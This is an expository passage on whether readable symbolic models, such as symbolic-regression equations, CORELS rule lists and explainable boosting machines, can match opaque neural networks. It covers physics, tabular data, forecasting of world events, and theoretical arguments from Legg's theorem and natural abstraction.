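P is the chance that a given wave is a rogue wave. The inputs are r, how closely the depth of a trough matches the height of the next crest; σ, the spread of wave directions in radians; s, the steepness; d, the water depth relative to the wavelength; and b, a measure of the range of wave frequencies. In an extreme sea with r = 0.88, σ = 0.23, s = 0.008, d = 0.6 and b = 0.14, the formula and the neural network both give about 0.00033, or one wave in 3,000.

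The network predicted slightly better than the equation in every set of conditions. Both beat existing wave theories on buoys whose data was not used to develop them, except in one type of shallow-water sea. The comparison slightly understates the accuracy lost by using a readable equation, because a few of the other 23 networks were more accurate than the one the equation approximates.

Wave researchers can also check the formula against existing theory, which predicts that the first part should be close to −12 + 4r. The search found −12 + 3.8r. The formula fails as σ approaches zero, because its probability grows without limit, which is impossible. The buoys had recorded no seas with σ much below 0.2, so no test on their data would have caught this. Häfner and colleagues noticed the problem by reading the formula and suggested a replacement term that gives similar predictions over the range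 in the data.

### Weather forecasting

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by calculating seven quantities: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the wind in three directions. The seven equations that connect them express Newton's second law in each direction, the conservation of mass, energy and water, and the relation between a gas's pressure, density and temperature.

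A modern forecasting centre applies these equations to every cell of a global grid, moving the simulated atmosphere forward a few minutes at a time. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the cells are about 9 km wide. The simulation is a world model without actions. Parameterizations approximate processes too small for the grid, such as individual showers, and scientists tune the constants in them against observations. The useful range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade.

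This is probably the best evidence that a symbolic model can predict a complex part of the real world. But the model took thousands of people to build, and its code is now so large that it is unclear whether anyone can still read it. Its success also doesn't show that an automatic search could have found the equations.

Neural networks have overtaken the physics-based models on many measures. Google DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's main set of physics-based forecasts on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, in a test on 2019 weather. ECMWF began running its own neural network, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. It reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

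These networks still depend on the equations. They are trained mainly on ERA5, which ECMWF produced with its physics-based model, and they usually start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather made partly with the same kind of model. They also do worse on weather outside the range of their training data. In 2025 comparisons, ECMWF's physics-based model had smaller errors than several leading networks on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

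Some models combine physical equations with machine learning to get the advantages of both. Google's NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network for processes the grid does not resolve. It was about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based forecasts up to 15 days ahead, but its developers say that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. ICON with the cloud equation is also a hybrid, but its machine-learned part is itself a readable equation. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead propose making a neural network's internal variables correspond to physical quantities.

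### Why physics suits symbolic models

In all these systems, a few variables capture most of what matters. The cloud and wave equations each use five, and Bjerknes needed seven. With so few variables, a search has far fewer formulas to try, and a person can examine the result one term at a time.

Physics also lets researchers reject some formulas before testing them. A formula that adds a temperature to a wind speed can't be right, and neither can a weather model that creates air from nothing. The cloud equation contains no conservation law, but it works inside a climate model built on several. The same laws hold off Chile and off California, so researchers can fit one formula to measurements from many places. The wave researchers had over 700 years of buoy recordings, and the cloud researchers had hundreds of millions of simulated samples. Data about people rarely has all these advantages,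 which makes rule lists and risk scores a harder test.

However, researchers had to derive some of the variables on the short lists from the data. Earlier wave researchers had already invented r, the most important input to the wave equation, so PySR did not have to discover it. Scientists calculate r from the whole spectrum of wave frequencies. When Häfner and colleagues left it out, the networks' predictions became far worse, even with other measures of the spectrum in its place.

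## Do short rules match opaque models on data about people and events?

Models only a few lines long often predict what people will do about as well as much larger opaque models, even though no conservation law governs events such as loan defaults and a pattern that holds in one town may fail in the next. However, the newest neural networks outperform these short models on many datasets, and language models dominate the forecasting of world events.

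### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. She is mainly talking about tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column has a natural meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. She argues that when the columns are well prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple methods. She and her co-authors repeated the point in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021).

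Rudin adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset are unfair to readable models, because people improve their data when they can see what a model does with it. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Fixing those improved the predictions much more than switching methods did, and the most accurate models in the end were short.

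In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. It won a prize, and she reports that readable and opaque models did equally well on the data.

Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model. But most of her examples come from her own projects, and she concedes that readable models take more expertise and computation to build.

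### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

Her best-known example predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:            predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and priors are 2 or 3: predict arrest
else if priors are more than 3:             predict arrest
else:                                       predict no arrest
```

The list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two previous offences ("priors") and no arrest for a 30-year-old with the same record. Anyone can also see that it ignores other facts, such as how long ago the offences took place.

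A program called CORELS found this list in records from Broward County, Florida. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) reports that the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each one wrongly, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their forms.

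COMPAS is right about 65% of the time on the Broward County data. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a regression using only age and number of past convictions is right about 67% of the time. Police rearrested about 45% of these defendants, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right about 55% of the time.

Matching COMPAS is weak evidence that short rules can match complex models in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, are a better comparison, and Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS matched them too.

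### How CORELS proves that its list is the best

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

R = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. With 200 possible conditions, there are about 8 million ways to choose and order three of them, and 300 billion ways to choose and order five. CORELS avoids checking most of these by using a method called branch and bound:

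1. It starts with an empty list and extends it one rule at a time.
2. For each partial list, it works out the lowest R that any extension could reach. The rules already in the list have made some mistakes, and later rules can't undo them, so the best case is that every remaining prediction is correct.
3. If even the best case is worse than the best complete list found so far, it discards the partial list and everything that could grow from it.
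4. Otherwise it completes the list with a default prediction, records the result if it is the best yet, and puts the possible extensions in a queue.
5. When the queue is empty, the best list on record must be optimal.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and a 34% error, so its R is 0.37. Suppose also that a partial list of two rules covers 80% of the defendants and already misclassifies 36% of all defendants. Any list that begins with those two rules must have an R of at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so CORELS can discard millions of longer lists without evaluating them.

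CORELS also rejects rules that apply to too few people to justify lengthening the list. When several partial lists contain the same rules in different orders, it keeps only the best order. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that CORELS can work through its queue in any order, which affects its speed but not the result. Angelino and colleagues report that, on datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of possible rules, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

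A learner that keeps only improvements never finds the grid world's door rule. CORELS, by contrast, keeps a partial rule list that scores badly unless it can prove that no extension will help. WorldCoder and its successors can't prove that further search is useless, because the language model may always have failed to generate a better program.

CORELS proves that a list is optimal only on the training data, and only among lists built from the conditions it was given. If the useful age cutoff is 27 and no condition uses that cutoff, CORELS will prove that some other list is optimal.

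### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin's explanation relies on the Rashomon set, not on a claim that the world is simple. This set contains every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. With limited, noisy data, very different models can fit about equally well, so the set can be huge. Rudin argues that if it is large and varied enough, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

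If a model is right 67% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 people will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. A test of that size can't reliably separate models whose accuracy differs by less than that.

Rudin presents the argument as a conjecture about what often happens. It makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Researchers can now check this for rule lists with the method in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022), which extends CORELS to find every list within the chosen margin so that an expert can pick the one that makes most sense.

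A model can also be in the Rashomon set and still be useless. In the grid world, the program without the door-opening rule is right in 199 of 200 cases, so it is in the set if the margin is 1%. Rudin's argument is about average accuracy, and it works best when no single rare case matters much more than the rest.

### Models that add up curves

Many of the most accurate readable models for tables are additive. An additive model gives each input its own curve, reads one number off each curve, and adds the numbers up:

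score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + f₃(asthma) + …

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then turns the score into a probability. Suppose a pneumonia model has a constant of −2.2 and adds 0.9 for a patient's age and 0.6 for fast breathing. The score is −0.7, which means a 33% risk of death. If the model also subtracts 0.4 for asthma, the score is −1.1 and the risk falls to 25%.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves from data. It takes each input in turn, fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors using only that input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. After thousands of rounds, it can add tables for a few pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other, such as age and blood pressure.

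The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective was of this type. It predicted at least as well as a random forest on the same data. A rule-learning program had first found the asthma pattern in the 1990s and produced it as an explicit rule. A neural network was more accurate than the rules, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

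An EBM with 50 inputs has at least 50 curves, so it is harder to grasp as a whole than a three-rule list. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes small decision trees and symbolic regression formulas as simulatable, the strictest of Lipton's three senses of transparency, but classes EBMs only as decomposable.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Individual examples can't show how often readable models match opaque ones, because researchers may publish the examples that suit them. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

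A larger comparison is less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) kept only 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier studies, after removing duplicates, artificial data, and datasets not collected for a real prediction task. Its public leaderboard now covers 99 versions of various methods, and *TabAbax* (2026) reproduced the leaderboard in November 2026.

The table shows how far each method's error is above the best method's, averaged across datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this gap as (error − best error)/error, so a method that was always the best would score 0%.

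| Method | Readable? | All 51 datasets | 38 datasets: predicting a category | 13 datasets: predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | no | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| CatBoost | no | 16.7% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| EBM | partly | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest | no | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Linear model | yes | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

CatBoost adds up the predictions of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Methods like this were the usual choice for data in tables when Rudin wrote her essay. Judging by the averages, an EBM's errors are only about 5% larger than CatBoost's, and an EBM does slightly better than a random forest overall, which is close to what Rudin claimed.

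But an EBM's errors are about a fifth larger than those of LimiX-2, a neural network trained in advance on many tables. On a yes-or-no problem where an EBM scores 0.850 out of 1, cutting its error by a fifth would raise the score to 0.880. Linear models, which are easier to read than EBMs, are much further behind, especially when predicting a number such as a price.

The table makes the EBM look slightly more readable than it is, because the score comes from a blend of several EBMs with different settings. With a single standard setting, the figure was 22.2%. The leaderboard also leaves out very short rule lists like the one from CORELS.

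Billa and colleagues compared short decision trees only with other readable methods. On 137 datasets with a number to predict, EBMs and symbolic regression did best, and trees did clearly worse. On 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, most methods' scores overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Short rules therefore seem to fall further behind other readable methods when predicting a number than when predicting a yes-or-no outcome. One likely reason is that a short rule list can produce only a few different numbers.

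Near ties do still happen. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared methods for detecting heart disease from health surveys. An EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL, a neural network pretrained on other tables, 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes. The EBM's predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the pretrained networks, so models with nearly the same accuracy disagreed about many individuals, as expected with a large Rashomon set.

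### A tie may mean that nobody can predict the outcome

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, used a study that had followed 4,242 American families from the birth of a child. They gave researchers 12,942 variables from the years up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether a parent had lost a job.

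The 160 teams that submitted predictions used methods ranging from simple regressions to complex machine learning. The organisers compared their predictions with those of a regression on four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or of something similar.

Salganik and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 0 is as accurate as predicting the average for every family and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best entries were only slightly better than the four-variable regression. The teams' methods also tended to be wrong about the same families.

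Neither the four-variable model nor the opaque models, which used thousands of variables, predicted the children's lives well. The four-variable model did nearly as well as the others because they gained little from the additional variables, so its result is not a clear success for readable models.

The same may be true of re-arrest. Suppose later events, such as finding a job or moving away, affect it so much that even the best possible prediction from court records would be right only 69% of the time. A three-rule list that is right 66% of the time would then be within three points of the maximum. Even if the causes of re-offending were very complicated, the list could come this close without capturing that complexity, because the records would contain little information about it.

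In the grid world, by contrast, a perfect model is always right, so a missing rule causes errors that a better model could avoid. When the opaque model is nearly always right, a tie is better evidence that readable models can handle complexity.

It is hard to know how predictable an outcome is. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge could see the outcomes of only about half the families, and finding complicated patterns may take far more data. A near-tie between two models also doesn't show that there is little left to find. In TabArena, an EBM came close to CatBoost, but newer networks predicted much better than both.

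### Forecasting world events

A forecaster asked whether a government will fall by June first has to decide which facts matter, because such questions don't come with a table of meaningful variables. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, combines questions about published data, such as share prices and economic statistics, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

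In July 2026 a system from the company Cassi AI ranked first among the AI entries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this system, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and a language model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

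The comparison has two weaknesses. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the Institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects strongly to this in *Not So Fast*. Entrants also receive the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, so an entrant could do well on these questions by copying it.

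Results from the forecasting site Metaculus also suggest that people and AI systems are now close in forecasting skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the site's summer tournament on August 20. In a separate contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds that four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

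None of these accounts describes an entrant that forecasts with readable rules, equations or a probabilistic program (code that represents uncertain events and calculates their probabilities). The systems whose methods the Institute describes all rely on language models. A language model can write out its reasons in English, but a reader can't run those reasons to reproduce the forecast, so they are not a symbolic model. Without scores for symbolic forecasters, we don't know how well they would do.

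A short formula would be a serious competitor to an opaque model on some questions. Suppose we want to predict whether a share price will be more than 5% higher after 30 trading days, and the price typically moves by 1% a day in either direction. If the daily moves are independent, the typical change over 30 days is 1% × √30, or about 5.5%, and the chance of a rise of more than 5% is about 18%. A formula for whether a minister will resign is much harder to write, because the deciding fact may be a scandal unlike any earlier case.

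Symbolic models might have a better chance on questions about the effects of an action, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Nobody can rerun history to check the answers, so the Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that lets researchers reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. The game's code contains its complete rules, so researchers could also test a readable world model this way and compare its forecasts with those of language models.

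## Must a powerful predictor be too complex to understand?

The readable models that predict well each cover a small part of the world, such as one game, one kind of wave or one county's court records. Some researchers argue that a model that covered much more would be too complex for anyone to read, however it was found. Their main mathematical support is Shane Legg's theorem that very general predictors have to be long. The theorem doesn't show whether a long model can be orderly enough to read, which depends mostly on how the world is structured.

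### Legg's theorem

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) is about predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data. He measured complexity by description length (also called Kolmogorov complexity), the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. For example, the endless sequence 010101… has a small description length.

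For any predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. We can build that sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. It first guesses 0, so we write 1. It then guesses 1, so we write 0. Continuing this way gives 101010…, a simple alternating pattern. A better predictor might guess the digit from two places back, starting with two guesses of 0. It predicts 101010… correctly after the first digit, but the same method now produces 11001100…, and it gets every digit of that wrong.

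The sequence that defeats a predictor is barely more complex than the predictor itself. A program can generate it using a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. Suppose the instruction takes 100 bits. A predictor of 10,000 bits then fails on a sequence whose description length is at most 10,100 bits. It follows that a predictor that learns every sequence of up to a million bits must be longer than 999,900 bits. If it were any shorter, the sequence that defeats it would be one of those it is supposed to learn. In general:

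if p learns every sequence with K ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c

Here p is the predictor, K is description length, and c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. Predictors that give probabilities have the same problem, because a similar sequence can keep them from doing much better than chance.

### What the theorem leaves open

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. If a million random bits are followed by 0s forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes about half a million mistakes and then no more. A short program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating pattern, however long. A predictor has to be long only if it must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity.

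Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies the next digit from one that has matched the sequence so far. Some programs stall and never produce another digit, and no general method can identify them. The predictor therefore has the number of programs that never stall built in, and it waits until that many have produced their next digit. This number takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, so the length that the theorem requires need not consist of knowledge about tires, storms or people.

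Legg traced the whole difficulty to sequences that take extremely long to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can generate the first n digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and copies the next digit from the first one that matches the digits so far. This covers any sequence a person could hope to simulate, but the predictor is far too slow to use. After 50 digits, it has to run about 2 × 10¹⁵ programs for 2 × 10¹⁵ steps each, which would take about 160,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second.

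A useful predictor also has to be fast, which brings back the difficulty. Legg points out that his proof still works if complexity includes computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. Every short, fast predictor fails on some sequence that a short, fast program can generate, as the two small examples did.

His last result is that once n is larger than about 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, although such predictors exist. If there were a proof, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, find it and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which the theorem rules out. Even someone who understood every line of a very general predictor would therefore have to rely partly on tests.

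The sequence in Legg's proof is also unusually adversarial, because the program that generates it contains a copy of the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts this way. Some real situations come closer, since a fraudster can probe a bank's detection rules and a trader can bet against a rival's known strategy. But for most of physics and medicine, the theorem is weak evidence that a good predictor must be long. In a comment on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), Ruthenis similarly objects that results of this kind concern objects so general that they lack the structure that makes practical problems solvable.

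### Where the world's detail has to go

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) uses Legg's theorem in a broader argument, which it describes as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. Wyeth thinks that a fairly short program for intelligence is possible, but that it would change as it learned until it looked like noise. Large neural networks already behave somewhat like this, since a fairly simple training procedure produces an extremely complicated network.

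The comparison with noise comes from compression. If every third digit in a file were 0, a shorter file could leave those digits out. A file that nobody can shorten has no such pattern left, so it looks random. Wyeth argues that if learning is a form of compression, deep knowledge will look random from the outside.

Data that can't be made any shorter can still be made readable with the right program. A compressed encyclopedia, for example, looks random until a short program unpacks it into English. Nobody has a program that turns a whole large neural network into readable text or code.

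Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which states that some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter on Wyeth's essay explains that the faster programs store answers instead of doing long calculations. This makes them longer, just as a table of every case in the grid world is quick to consult but far longer than the ten-line program.

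Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more practical argument in another comment on the same essay. If programmers write facts like "tires are usually black" into an intelligent system's source code, he argues, the code will be enormous and hard to follow, because the world is complicated. If they don't, the code must define a learner that discovers such facts. That learner might be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was also short and clear, and nobody can read the resulting model.

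Byrnes's argument is better evidence about ordinary prediction than Legg's theorem, because it doesn't depend on a sequence designed to defeat the predictor. A model that knows about tires and thousands of other things has to store that knowledge, and the amount could be very large. Reading the 30 million assertions in Cyc at ten seconds each would take about 40 years of full-time work. But a large model could still be made of parts as readable as "tires are usually black." The argument doesn't settle whether learned knowledge has to be as hard to read as GPT-3.

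### Ruthenis's case for an orderly model

When a commenter on *Research Agenda* cited Legg's theorem, Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind. People can still use it by looking up the article they need and ignoring the rest. Ruthenis expects a good model of the world to be similar, with small modules that a reader can find and understand separately.

Wikipedia shows that a long text can be well organised, but it is a limited comparison because people wrote it for other people and it doesn't have to calculate anything. A reader can learn about tires from one article, but predicting whether a particular car will stop in time may require combining facts about its tires, brakes and driver, the road surface and the rain in the right way.

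Ruthenis expects such combinations to be manageable because the world seems to divide into levels, each simple once the previous ones are understood. Biologists explain a body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells. The same approach works from the top down. To predict how a political crisis will affect a friend's job, we can estimate its effect on the economy, then the friend's company, then the job, without modelling every other company. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand a great deal this way, so Ruthenis concludes that the world must have this structure.

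That conclusion may rest on a biased sample, because people can explain only the parts of the world they understand. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), a yearly progress report on abstraction research, gives the example of methanol, which freezes at about −98°C. No textbook gives an intuitive reason why the freezing point isn't −96°C. A molecular simulation can produce the right figure, and people can read its code, but nobody writes an explanation because it would have to account for a huge number of interactions at once. Another commenter thinks rules of thumb and comparisons with other molecules might explain why the freezing point isn't −108°C. How much of the world has simple levels may therefore depend on how precise the predictions have to be.

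Ruthenis next argues that compression would find the levels automatically. The shortest description of a thousand dogs gives their shared features once, and then how each dog differs. To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. Some unfamiliar vocabulary might describe the world more briefly, but the compressor would first have to define it in Python. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps a person could follow. Defining the vocabulary with a neural network should make the description too long, because it would have to include every number in the network.

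But a description can use a neural network without listing its numbers. A compressed file could consist of a short training program and a series of corrections. When someone opens the file, the program starts with an untrained network, which predicts the next word. The file supplies just enough information to correct the prediction, the network learns from the right word, and the process repeats. This rebuilds the network's numbers, so the file doesn't need to store them. Wyeth describes something close to this, a short, clear learner that produces an opaque result. A readable model might still give a shorter file, because an untrained network needs many corrections at first, but nobody has shown that it would.

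Ruthenis also argues that translating a model into a readable language adds only a fixed overhead, because any general-purpose programming language can run an interpreter for any other. The overhead in length is fixed, but a Python program that runs a neural network is no easier to understand than the network. The shortest Python program for any task is also likely to be hard to read, since clear names and comments add length. Ruthenis expects some of these problems and thinks practical adjustments could deal with them.

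### Natural abstraction

Ruthenis relies on natural abstraction, the idea that some high-level concepts are properties of the world, so very different minds will arrive at the same ones. If that is right, an automatic learner and its human readers could end up with the same vocabulary of objects.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give part of this idea a precise form. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, and the two agents may use different ones. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

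mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once we know Λ, neither part gives us any more information about the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If we know the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules on one side of the box gives us no more information about those on the other side. We can also measure the temperature from either side alone.

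Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. Either part of the data alone reveals Alice's latent, so the two parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts share, so it must contain hers. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee.

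The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, both batches have the same majority side about 98% of the time. The bias is the only connection between the batches, so anyone who knows it can nearly always say which side came up more often in either batch.

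This supports part of Ruthenis's case. If "door" and "temperature" are natural latents, an opaque model that predicts as well as a readable one must also contain the information they represent. But the theorem assumes that the agents already divide the world into the same two parts and agree on every prediction about them. Natural latents also don't always exist. Suppose two towns are equally rainy and have the same weather, wet or dry, on 80% of days. Their weather is related, but neither town's weather reveals any shared fact with certainty, so there is no exact natural latent. Much data about people seems to be like this.

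Even when natural latents exist, they are only part of a predictor. *The Plan* explains why a few variables can summarise a gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help with prediction. The theory may identify these as the right variables, but it doesn't provide the laws that connect them. *The Plan* lists finding those laws among the problems still to solve, along with representing the variables and filling in small-scale details from a high-level description.

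### Three unsolved problems and their cost

Ruthenis divides the task of building a readable model of the world into three problems.

- Abstraction-learning means finding high-level variables when the low-level ones are already known, such as getting from a cell's molecules to the cell. Ruthenis considers the theory here well developed.
- "Truesight" means recognising a known thing when it appears in a new place or form. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid world where simple rules switch cells on and off, a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. No fixed set of cells is the glider, so a learner has to follow the pattern from one set to another. Ruthenis has an informal account of how this might work but no formal one.
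- Dataset-assembly means deciding which observations to group together so that there is something consistent to learn from. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, calls the map of this problem "pretty blank".

Forming a concept and recognising examples of it depend on each other. A learner needs many examples of gliders to form the concept, but it can't collect them until it can recognise a glider. The systems that learn games as programs mostly avoid this difficulty, because people or other software give them a list of objects.

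The best-developed part of the plan also requires an enormous search. Ruthenis's Part 1 describes a procedure that checks every possible group of variables for information the variables share and for information that only the group as a whole contains. For example, if a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both positions is enough. The procedure adds a new variable for each group like this and then examines every group in the enlarged collection. Five starting variables become 31, which can form about 2 billion groups. Ten become 1,023, which can form about 10³⁰⁸.

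Ruthenis acknowledges this "computational intractability" and says a practical version would need rules of thumb for choosing which groups to examine. That raises Lighthill's question again of where the rules of thumb will come from. The extra variables also conflict with the aim of finding the shortest description. Two independent switches carry two bits, but the procedure uses three to describe them, one for each switch and one for the lamp. Ruthenis is unsure whether this is a fatal problem or a small inconvenience.

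One commenter on *Research Agenda*, who has published research on learning programs from examples, thinks the plan would require almost completely solving that field's central problem. Ruthenis, who estimated in 2025 that the work would take three to five years, replied that different tools can make problems much easier, as cars made it possible to travel fast without breeding better horses. Ruthenis also points out that people build models of the world with reasonable resources. This shows that good models are feasible, but it is weaker evidence that readable ones are, because a brain doesn't store its knowledge in a form that anyone else can read.

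Another commenter objects that a model could include endless detail. Someone who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could discover far more about them than anyone has ever known, so a learner without goals would have no basis for deciding what to leave out. Ruthenis would limit the model by choosing its data. The model could also store general parts and combine them only when someone asks a question, as people can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea. This would save a lot of space if the parts combine in simple ways.

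### How many things interact at once?

If each part of a model can affect any other, reading the parts separately won't reveal what they do together. Ruthenis's approach therefore works best if interactions are sparse, meaning that each thing directly affects only a few others.

With 100 kinds of object, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. The table shows how many rules a model would need in three cases, assuming each interaction needs its own rule.

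| Interactions | 100 kinds of object | 1,000 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind interacts with five others, in pairs | 250 | 2,500 |
| Every pair has its own rule | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Every triple has its own rule | 161,700 | about 166 million |

At one minute per rule, the first model of 100 kinds takes about four hours to read, the second takes two working weeks, and the third takes 16 months. The differences in reading time grow quickly as the models cover more of the world.

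Ruthenis's approach could work even when interactions are numerous, if they follow a few general rules. For example, every mass attracts every other mass, but a single equation covers all the pairs. Combinations of medicines are harder, because the effect of taking two together often can't be predicted from a general rule.

The evidence so far is mixed. Explainable boosting machines, which use only single inputs and a few pairs, come close to CatBoost on ordinary tables of data, so CatBoost seems to gain little from combinations of three or more inputs. The newest neural networks do better, perhaps because they use interactions among many inputs or because they were first trained on other tables. But some rules in OPINE-World's games clearly involve three objects at once.

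Researchers could measure this by building symbolic models of the same real system with more and more kinds of object. They might start with traffic data on 25 kinds of road user, vehicle and obstacle, then move to 50, 100 and 200. At each size, they would improve the model until its held-out accuracy was within a fixed margin of the best opaque model's, then record its length. If interactions are sparse or follow general rules, going from 100 kinds to 200 should at most double the length. If every pair needs its own rule, the length should roughly quadruple, and if every triple does, it should grow about eightfold. Artificial games wouldn't settle the question, because their designers decide how many things interact.

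The researchers should also count how many rules the model uses for each prediction. If that number stays at about 20 while the whole model grows from a thousand rules to a million, the model is like Wikipedia in the way Ruthenis hopes. If the number grows with the model, even a single prediction will eventually be too complicated to follow.

A third test would limit the model to single objects, then allow pairs, then triples, to find the point where its accuracy stops improving. With 100 kinds of object, getting 100 examples of each triple would require about 16 million examples if each contained only one triple. In a smaller dataset, triples might seem unimportant only because most of them rarely appear.

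## Does a large symbolic model stay readable?

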